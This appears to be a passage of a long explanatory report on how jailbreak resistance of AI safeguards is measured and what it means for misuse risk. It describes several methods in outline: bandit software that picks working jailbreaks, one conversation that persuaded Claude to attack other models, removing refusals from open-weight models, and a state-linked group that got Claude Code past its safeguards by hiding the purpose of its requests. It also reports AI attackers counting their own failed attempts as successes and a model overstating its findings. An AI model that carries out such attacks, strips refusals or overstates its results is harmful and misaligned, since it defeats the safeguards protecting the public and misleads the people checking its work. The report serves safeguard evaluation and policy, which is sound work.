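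To separate the causes, a tester would have to change one thing at a time. For example, the same team could attack the same version twice, first seeing only the answers and then also seeing the classifier labels, but it would have learned something from the first attempt. Using two equally skilled teams would avoid that problem, but nobody knows how to match teams by skill.

Until someone runs such a test, the two results mark the ends of a range. GPT-5.6 Sol can withstand someone who works through well-known techniques without adapting, but not experts who can see how its cyber safeguards respond. Many worrying attackers fall in between. They are skilled and persistent but have only an ordinary account, and neither test shows how long they would need to break the safeguards.

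### Newer models

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked it with grey-box access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without impairing the model's ability to do the work. For cyber misuse, testers checked this on a small part of ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing software exploits, and then on the full benchmark.

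This looks like a clear improvement on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not state how many hours the four organisations worked, so the two models can't be compared on that measure. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra also includes no safeguard test by the UK institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 every time. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, which the company then worked to block. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, which may be why they succeeded where the outside teams did not.

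The machine time isn't comparable either. OpenAI estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, against 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the lower figure covers only one measured part of the automated testing and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attack programs accomplish more in each hour.

Data on how often attacks succeed also suggest progress. OpenAI ran its own set of cyber jailbreak tests and found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a higher refusal rate on these tests is probably also harder for an expert to break, but nobody knows how many more hours it would take.

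Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Their system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A time measured on one version may therefore overstate the time needed to jailbreak the next.

### How much luck is in a single time

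A search that ends with its first find gives one number, and the same team might have got a very different number on another day. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak in the next hour stays the same however long the search has lasted. If the average time to a find is T hours, the chance that a search is still going after t hours is

P = e^(−t/T)

Under this assumption, a single search that takes seven hours is weak evidence about the average, because seven hours falls within the middle 90% of outcomes for any average between about 2.3 and 136 hours.

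Comparisons have the same problem. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). Luck would produce a gap of at least fourfold one time in five, so a rise from two hours to eight would be weak evidence of progress. The institute's gap was about 42-fold, and luck alone would produce one at least that large only about 2% of the time. However, the institute presented the pair as an example, and a striking gap is easier to find among many pairs. The change in method is better evidence of progress, because a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first system, while breaking the second required inventing a new method.

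Assuming a constant chance is also too simple. Experts learn about a system as they attack it, so their chances may rise over the first few hours and then fall once they have used up their best ideas. Testing with several teams would show how much the times vary, but few teams have the skill and access, and those that do are expensive.

These teams also carry knowledge from one model to the next. OpenAI sees this as an advantage of working with the same private organisations over many launches, because they already know its policies and safeguards. But it also makes their hours harder to interpret. If a team needs six hours for one model and six for its successor, the safeguards may have stayed the same, or the safeguards and the team may have improved at the same pace. A newcomer would probably have needed more time for both models.

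### "None found in 100 hours"

Some searches stop because time or money runs out. Suppose a team reports that it attacked a model for 100 hours and found no universal jailbreak. This establishes only that the team, with its access and methods, would have needed more than 100 hours on that occasion. The true figure could be 101 hours, or there could be no universal jailbreak to find.

Even the team's own average could be well below 100 hours. The table uses the same formula as before.

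| Team's average time to a find | Chance of finding nothing in 100 hours |
|---|---|
| 25 hours | 2% |
| 33 hours | 5% |
| 50 hours | 14% |
| 100 hours | 37% |
| 1,000 hours | 90% |

By the usual 5% standard, the empty search rules out an average below about 33 hours and nothing more.

The result rules out even less about what other teams could find. Suppose the first team specialises in disguising text, and the developer has trained its filters heavily against disguised text. A second team specialises in steering a model through long conversations, which the filters handle badly, and finds a universal jailbreak in five hours. The first team's report was accurate, but another 100 hours of the same work might not have changed it, because the team was using the kind of attack the filters were trained to stop. The Astra tests were somewhat similar, in that four outside teams found nothing that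 qualified, while OpenAI's staff, who could see more, found jailbreaks.

How the hours are divided also matters. One person working for 100 hours and ten people working for ten hours each add up to the same total. If it takes 30 hours to learn how a system's filters respond, none of the ten will get that far unless they share what they learn. But ten people bring more varied ideas, and one of them may try something in the first hour that the lone expert would never have thought of. The same caution applies to the hours Anthropic counts in its bounty programmes, where many people work separately.

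### "Broken in 30 minutes"

Security vendors sometimes announce that they broke a new model in 30 minutes, but don't publish a protocol. Even if true, such a claim can't be compared with the institute's times, because "broke" might mean anything from getting a single answer to a mildly harmful question to finding a universal jailbreak that produces accurate answers.

The 30 minutes can be misleading too. If eight people each spend half an hour on each of five models and the company announces the fastest success, the reported time is 30 minutes or less, but the total work was 20 hours. If they started with a jailbreak they had developed on an earlier model, the reported time also leaves out the weeks they spent developing it. A reader would need to know what counted as success, how many requests the attack was tried on, which safeguards were on, what the testers could see, and how many attempts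 on other models had failed.

The UK AI Security Institute also falls short of that standard in some ways. It doesn't name the two models it compared, and it withholds details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the work. But it does say what the attack had to achieve, which subject it covered, and whether the expert used a known weakness or had to find a new one. That is enough information to compare its two figures, 10 minutes and seven hours, with each other, but not with figures from other sources.

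According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that target a model's cybersecurity safeguards. A shared scale would at least make it harder to call every harmful answer a jailbreak.

### Five steps for judging safeguards

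Expert hours are one kind of evidence, and someone still has to decide whether they are enough. The UK AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process for deciding this, with a template of questions for developers to answer. The table sets OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 beside each step, although OpenAI did not organize its account around these steps.

| Step | What the institute recommends | What OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 |
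|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Say what the safeguards must prevent, by which attackers and under what assumptions | Prevent help with several catastrophic cyberattacks, and prevent broad exploitation by moderately skilled people with few resources |
| 2. Set out a plan | List the safeguards that will protect the deployed system | Trained refusals, classifiers, a monitoring model, action against accounts, and vetted access for sensitive work |
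| 3. Document the evidence | Use red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, and involve third parties | Tests by the UK institute and four private organisations, and the automated search |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Test again as new jailbreaks appear and best practice changes | Continued testing after launch and a rapid-response team |
| 5. Decide whether it is enough | Justify the conclusion, let relevant outsiders criticise it, and publish it with redactions if necessary | An internal advisory group made a recommendation, the company decided, and it published a summary |

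The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". A tester can show that the second statement is false, unlike the original rule, which still holds when a user breaks it.

Expert hours belong in the third step. The institute's wording allows evidence about individual safeguards as well as the whole system, and the institute asks for outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The fourth step exists because an expert-hour score goes out of date. A system that withstood seven hours of expert attack in spring may fail within minutes by autumn if someone has published a new technique since.

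Getting from the third step to the fifth is harder. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" to find one, but it does not specify how many hours. The institute's finding of new jailbreaks within hours therefore does not settle whether OpenAI met this aim. The testers were also far better informed than the moderately skilled attackers in OpenAI's threat model. A defender of the launch can argue that those attackers would have needed much longer, but a critic can reply that OpenAI has not shown how much longer.

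A developer could settle part of this argument by writing down, before testing begins, how many hours of expert work its safeguards should withstand, in which domain and with what access. If a team broke them sooner, the safeguards would have failed the developer's own requirement.

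## How expert attacks become easy to use

If novices can use the attacks that experts have already found, a developer can't assume that novices will manage only light attacks and that harder ones will come only from experts. Suppose an expert spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and passes it to a thousand people, who each need ten minutes to apply it. The average effort, counting the expert's, is about 16 minutes a person. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten people have used it, the average is more than nine hours.

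The simplest way for a novice to attack without expertise is to copy an existing jailbreak. A novice can also run a tool that chooses a jailbreak, have another AI model carry out the attack, or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Copying a jailbreak

A copied jailbreak is most useful if it is universal and also transfers, meaning it works on many models. Transfer is common but uneven. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that some strategies invented by people carry over well to other models, although automated methods rarely find them. By contrast, AI attackers trained to break one model often do badly against newer ones.

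Patching shortens the time a jailbreak works. A patch that covers only the exact wording stops the least skilled users first, because someone who understands why the jailbreak worked can reword it, while someone who merely copied it has to wait for a new version.

People can also teach the method instead of passing on the prompt. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with faulty weapons, new explosive devices and attack plans. A trained person can adapt to a patch, though training takes longer than copying a prompt.

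Other attackers can't copy a jailbreak while it stays secret. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks therefore scores how easily an attacker could obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease of obtaining it, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person reported in confidence, gets zero. If such a jailbreak leaks, its severity score can rise suddenly, even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed.

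### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer is more likely to patch a jailbreak before it spreads if the person who found it can report it. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave of FAR.AI describe the reporting channels that existed in August 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the reporter may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | people the company accepts | nothing without the company's consent |
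| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | anyone, without payment | the findings, once the timing is agreed, and the same jailbreak to other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta | no dedicated channel, since their security programmes exclude jailbreaks | no agreed terms |

Companies have a good reason to require silence at first, because a published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreements have no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The agreements also leave unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. In that case, secrecy keeps the jailbreak from both novices and developers who could patch it.

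Google has argued that a disclosure programme is unsuited to jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They tried Google's forms and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak's method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The pair suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence.

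Both writers have a stake in the dispute. Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. But British government agencies had already raised some of the same questions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the first bounty programmes but warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work. They also listed attacks that transfer between models as an open problem.

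Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about such weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use this agreement. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, which would grade each report, notify every affected company at once and let the finder publish after a fixed period. Ordinary software has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre.

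A clearinghouse could reduce how long a jailbreak keeps working on every model it affects. But the clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so a break-in could do far more damage than a leak from one company.

### A tool that chooses the jailbreak

Hundreds of jailbreaks are public, but a novice may not know which ones still work on a given model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* tests whether software can learn to identify them. The researchers ran 70 known jailbreaks against 15 open-weight models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

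They treated the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know the machines' odds must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to ones that have paid out. Here each jailbreak is a machine, and a harmful answer is a payout. The software gradually uses the successful jailbreaks more often.

In the learning phase, the software sent 9,036 harmful requests, with one jailbreak each. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every request would have taken more than 630,000 queries. The researchers then measured success on 1,239 new requests, which they had checked by hand. Another language model judged the answers.

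Without a jailbreak, the models answered about 44% of the new requests on average. The best single jailbreak raised this to about 73%. The software did better with one try per request, and with five tries it succeeded 97% of the time. The learning mattered most on models that resist the jailbreaks that work best overall. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of those jailbreaks succeeded only 6% of the time, while the software found less obvious ones and succeeded 49% of the time.

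The requests behind the 97% figure covered finance, education, healthcare and law as well as cybersecurity and public harm, and the models answered almost half of them without a jailbreak. The leading commercial models in FAR.AI's tests refused nearly every plain request, so they were much harder targets. The judge also checked only whether answers were harmful, so the figure doesn't show that a novice could act on them.

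A novice who ran the learning phase on a commercial service would have to send thousands of harmful requests, which account monitoring might well detect. The researchers therefore also had the software learn on one model and attack another. When it learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3, it succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model. Someone could run the learning phase this way on their own computer, where no developer would see it.

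The method transferred less well to a commercial system. After learning on a small Llama model, the software succeeded on 21% of requests to Grok. This was the researchers' only test on a closed model, and they call it preliminary. The success rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

The tool can also supply some of the subject knowledge. The researchers used language models to turn simple requests into complex ones, which take specialised knowledge to write. Without a jailbreak, the target models answered 50% of the complex requests and 39% of the simple ones. With jailbreaks, complexity raised the success rate by only about 9 percentage points on average, though by as much as 26 for some. A novice who gets a technical answer this way still has to understand it.

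The study shows that software can replace the skill of choosing among known jailbreaks, at least against open-weight models, but the software can't invent a new one when none of them works.

### AI models as attackers

A language model can invent new attacks as well as choose among old ones. The commercial models that are best at this usually refuse to help, but *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around the refusals. An experienced red-teamer developed a conversation that persuaded one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attack other models. The same conversation, unedited, also worked on 10 of the 12 other models the researchers tested, so the expert's one-time effort produced many AI attackers.

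Each attacker planned an approach, held a conversation with the target and reviewed what had gone wrong before trying again. It had up to ten conversations using its own ideas, then up to ten for each of eight strategies written by human red-teamers, for a maximum of 90 attempts at one request. A separate model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, because the attackers had too often counted their own failures as successes.

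On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke GPT-4o's safeguards 97.5% of the time, about as often as expert humans did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target. The best attacker against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and the human strategies helped more than they did against GPT-4o. No attacker produced a useful attack in its first conversation with GPT-4o, so most of their success came from learning from failures.

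Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions and let them attack nine targets without further human supervision, using 70 harmful requests. They report an overall success rate of 97.14% and conclude that jailbreaking has become an "inexpensive activity accessible to non-experts". That rate equals 68 out of 70, so they probably counted a request as broken if any attacker succeeded against any target. If so, a typical pairing of attacker and target may have had a much lower success rate.

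Attackers can therefore buy some of an expert's skill by paying for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. This gets them the persistence and general craft of a good red-teamer, which in 2025 was enough to break some widely used models. It is harder to buy a new idea for defeating a strong safeguard. Kritz and colleagues still needed human strategies to get the best results on their harder target, and the UK institute's experts found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's very large automated search.

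A company that sells access to a model can also train it to refuse to help with jailbreaking, and can ban customers who ask for such help. Neither measure stops someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its refusals.

### Predicting success from the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues tested how an AI attacker's success depends on its own abilities and those of its target. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used these models to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. They tried four published attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts each, and kept the best method's result for each pairing.

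Capability here means a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Stronger models were better attackers, and the relationship was close to linear. Most stronger models were also harder to attack. Attackers did well when they scored at least as high as their target, and much worse when they scored lower.

The researchers defined the capability gap using the logit, which turns a share p into log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's:

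gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a straight line for the logit of the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests broken:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Converted back to percentages, this line becomes an S-shaped curve. The median curve across most of the targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, and predicts a success rate of about 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. A curve fitted to one family of open-weight models also came close to the results on newer commercial models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had left out of the fit.

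The same formula predicts that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, because a person's abilities stay roughly fixed and the gap shifts in the models' favor. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. The table shows their median curve applied to that attacker.

| Target's exam score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
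| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The predictions in the lower rows depend on small differences between high exam scores. Four more correct answers in a hundred cut the predicted success rate from 11% to under 1%, but such a small improvement seems unlikely to make a model 15 times harder to trick.

An exam score is also a rough measure of jailbreaking skill. The attackers' success correlated somewhat more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with those in science and mathematics, which suggests that persuasion matters. The researchers point out that people keep learning and can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request.

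The UK institute's data fit the prediction poorly. In its competition with Gray Swan, capability explained just under 10% of the variation in robustness, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' curve explained 83% of the variation among their targets after they left out four models. Part of the difference may be that Panfilov's team tested targets ranging from small, weak models to o3, and a wide range makes a trend easier to see. The team also used open-weight models as attackers, which most of the commercial targets easily outscored, while the institute used people.

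The four excluded models were early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. This supports Davies's view that developers' efforts have improved safeguards more than rising intelligence has. He adds that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, so its skill has grown too.

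A human attacker can also use AI. Anyone who can get the newest model to do the attacking starts with no capability gap. When Kritz and colleagues had models attack copies of themselves, success rates rose over 12 months by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models, which means the models' ability to attack was improving faster than their defenses.

Weaker attackers may also have a way around the gap. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes attacker models with only about a billion parameters that, after special training, jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework might miss such cases, because such training can improve a model's attacks without improving its exam score.

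### Switching to an easier model

A novice who can't break one model can try another. Davies reports that his team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak the newest models, depending on the company, and FAR.AI also found a large gap in price.

Open-weight models are even easier to attack. The written summary of Davies's 2025 talk gives a 15-fold difference between them and closed systems. He did not give that figure in the talk, where he said only that there had been "much, much less progress" when attackers can alter the weights. The figure presumably compares hours of expert work, which was his measure throughout. If so, when a closed system takes five hours to break, an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes.

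On this reading, the ratio describes how long an expert needs to find an attack. It probably understates how much easier an open-weight model is for a novice. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from their attacking models with fewer than about 1,500 training examples. After one person has done this, others can download the altered copy and ask it plain questions without needing a jailbreak or an account that someone could close.

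A novice who switches to an open model gives up some capability. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated, based on outside data, that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and the International AI Safety Report (2025) put the lag at less than a year. A novice who wants help that only the newest closed models can give still has to get past their safeguards. For anything an older model could already do, waiting a few months may be easier than finding a jailbreak.

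Developers can make switching less useful by removing dangerous material from an open-weight model's training data, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. In October 2026, the UK's AISI reported on its blog that this worked well in models of proteins, but it also found that further training might undo the protection.

### Attacks that stay expert

Some attacks remain out of a novice's reach even after an expert has found them, for example because the developer detects and patches them quickly. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A jailbreak may escape notice for longer if its finder uses it sparingly, but sharing it widely makes detection more likely.

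An attack may also depend on the details of one system, such as how its filters pass a request from one to the next. It would then achieve little against another company's model, and even an update to the same model might break it. Specially trained attackers, for example, transfer poorly to other systems. This protection is weaker where companies use similar safeguards, since an attack on one may work on the others.

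An attack stays expert if each use takes expert judgement, such as interpreting every refusal and deciding what to try next. High computing costs alone offer less protection, because a novice can pay for computing without understanding the attack. AI attackers can already supply much of the judgement needed against weaker safeguards, so fewer attacks are likely to stay expert unless safeguards improve at least as fast as the attackers.

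## What attack effort says about real-world risk

A jailbreak that takes experts seven hours to find is better news for a developer than one that takes ten minutes, but neither figure measures how much harm the safeguards prevent. The amount of harm prevented also depends on who the attackers are, how long they keep trying, and what they can do with the answers.

### The attackers that companies plan for

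Developers describe the attackers they have in mind in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of engineering and producing a threat without a person. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

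OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, distinguishes between helping experts and helping novices. A model that gives experts only minor help stays in the lowest of its three tiers, while one that gives novices meaningful help is placed in the middle tier.

OpenAI's older document defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its newer one includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A lone attacker is far more likely to kill 50 people than thousands, so the lower threshold covers more unskilled attackers. Timm and colleagues note that lone actors have already used models to plan mass shootings and bombings.

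OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend mainly on what the model can do, not on who uses it. A model is rated High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The newer framework uses almost the same wording but adds that the help goes to "small organizations". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which depends on how much additional harm a model would cause. The same model could therefore be High for OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's thresholds may also change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

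Anthropic made a similar distinction between attackers in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Another covered substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes with expert teams. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy, but the May 2026 version still has a threshold specifically for producing novel chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber abilities, but no threshold commits it to adding safeguards.

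METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and includes the wording of each biology threshold. The table shows the attackers that five of the companies named.

| Company | Less skilled attackers | More skilled or better-funded attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | an expert |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | moderately resourced state programmes |
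| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | no separate level |
| Meta | small cells with low or moderate skill | well-resourced groups of highly skilled people |
| Microsoft | low-skilled people, or people with a scientific education | experts with PhD-level education |

Microsoft's scale shows most clearly why the attacker's skill matters, because its ratings rise as more people become able to make the same weapon. A model that helps an expert develop a known weapon is a Medium risk. The risk is High if the model gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary scientific education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

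These definitions describe an attacker's knowledge of biology or chemistry, not their skill at jailbreaking. A developer that wants to stop novices as OpenAI defines them therefore can't assume that blocking light attacks is enough.

### Safeguard levels

Companies have no agreed way of saying which of these attackers their safeguards can stop. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research centre on AI governance, proposes composite "safeguard levels". An evaluator would combine the results for refusals, filters, access controls and monitoring after release, then judge whether the safeguards together are adequate against a given threat actor. For example, one level might be enough against a novice with an ordinary account, while a well-funded team would require a higher one.

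Most current evaluations examine only the safeguards closest to the model, so they can't support a level of this kind. GovAI recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. Developers should report this separately for each major way they offer the model, because a company may put stricter filters on its public chatbot than on a service for vetted researchers. They should also specify how they will strengthen the safeguards as a model becomes more helpful for biology, even if it hasn't crossed the next threshold.

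The levels are still a rough proposal, and they would have the same problems as the measurements they are based on. For example, an evaluator could not yet certify a system against skilled teams with ordinary access, because nobody has measured how long such teams would take to jailbreak one.

### The case for stopping light attacks

If a developer can stop light attacks but not expert ones, it might still claim to have removed most of the risk. The claim rests on four premises:

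1. The people who gain most from a model's help are unskilled.
2. Unskilled people cannot mount expert attacks.
3. They cannot obtain expert attacks from anyone else.
4. Skilled people, who can mount expert attacks, gain little from the model.

If all four are true, the people who can get past the safeguards hardly need the model's help to cause harm. The argument is attractive because it means safeguards don't have to be perfect. It also requires that people who lack skill in the harmful subject lack skill in jailbreaking too, or that someone with only one of these skills can't find a partner with the other.

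### How much novices gain

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much models help people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological disasters. They recruited ten people without a scientific or technical background, who alternated between working with and without models. They also recruited 47 people with a technical background and programming experience, most of whom did one long task either with or without models. The tasks came from eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants working with models could use several of the leading ones of mid-2025, and those working without them had only the internet.

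Models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 3.4-fold. The published figure of 4.16 times as accurate is higher and appears to be an odds ratio, since its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The gain is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%.

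The exception was a long virology task, where the group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task. They suggest that the task therefore tested reading more than searching for information, which left less for a model to add. Refusals by some models and an error in the instructions make the result less certain. If this explanation is right, part of the gain on other tasks came from finding the right source, which an attacker might be able to do without a model.

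All these tasks were digital. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless procedures in a real laboratory, similar to those for producing a virus. Among participants who could use models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The trial found no sign that models help novices finish such work.

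The trial also can't rule out a substantial benefit, because only about four people in one group and five in the other finished. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The models were from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at diagnosing what went wrong in the lab.

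The two studies are compatible, since a novice may get much better at answering questions about an experiment and remain poor at carrying it out. Digital help can still matter when laboratory work usually fails. For example, if a novice has a 50% chance of getting each of four planning stages right and a 5% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work that follows, the whole project succeeds about 0.3% of the time (0.5⁴ × 0.05). If a model raises the chance for each planning stage to 70% and doesn't help with the laboratory work, the project succeeds about 1.2% of the time, which is roughly four times as often, although most attempts still fail.

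Novices also have trouble knowing when a model is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used models and said they were 100% confident in an answer were right only about 45% of the time. Such errors are more serious in a laboratory than in an exam, because they could waste weeks of work and the novice might never discover which step was at fault.

So the evidence only partly supports the premise about who gains most. Novices gain a lot of knowledge, but the people most able to turn it into a weapon may be those who have some practical training but lack a specialist's knowledge of the particular threat. They fit OpenAI's definition of a novice better than the everyday one.

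### Whether safeguards stop the unskilled

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the novices with access to models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly reduced dangerous use.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Language models derived it from what participants wrote about their work, so it includes anyone who didn't mention a problem. Participants may also have asked many questions that the models would answer for any biology student. A participant who met no refusal didn't need a jailbreak, so the result doesn't show whether that person could have made one. The participants were novices in biology, as the study required, but some had experience in testing models or writing prompts, and the group included expert red-teamers.

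That mixture shows how easily a group of biology novices can include people who know how to handle a language model. Safeguards have also become stronger on some systems since mid-2025, so today's novices might do worse against the best-defended models. We don't know whether they could mount an expert attack on those models, because the published times for expert attacks come from professionals, most of whom had inside help.

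The premise that novices can't obtain an expert attack is the weakest of the four, because they can copy a shared jailbreak, run a tool or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

However, a light safeguard could stop more people than the jailbreaks available to them would suggest. A person planning a serious crime has reason not to ask for help, because the stranger who supplies a jailbreak may talk to the police. Many would-be attackers are also impulsive or disorganised, and a refusal might be enough to make them give up. No published study has measured how many people with harmful intentions give up when a model refuses.

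### What skilled attackers gain

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the important decisions. The group got past the safeguards by hiding the purpose of its requests.

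These attackers evidently thought the model was worth using even though they already had skill, money and a target list, which counts against the premise that skilled people gain little. The likely gain was in scale, because a team that automates most of its routine work can attack more organisations at once, even if the model does nothing that its members couldn't do themselves. The model also made mistakes, such as overstating what it had found, so people still had to check its work.

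The campaign is one case, and the account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Cases also become known only when someone detects them, so they may show the less careful attackers. Still, the campaign shows that a capable group can find a commercial model useful and may not need an expert jailbreak. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that these attackers spent many hours defeating the filters, and they had little reason to if a simpler approach was working.

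Newer models offer a skilled team more than older ones did. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A state agency employs a limited number of people who can do this, so a model like Astra could add to its capacity.

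Skilled people might gain in biology as well. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical troubleshooting questions, even in the experts' own specialities. In their own study, models working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, compared with 33% for experts who had only the internet. Such scores make it hard to assume that experts have nothing to learn from a model, though they don't show that a model can help an expert create a new threat. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons exist because both companies take that possibility seriously.

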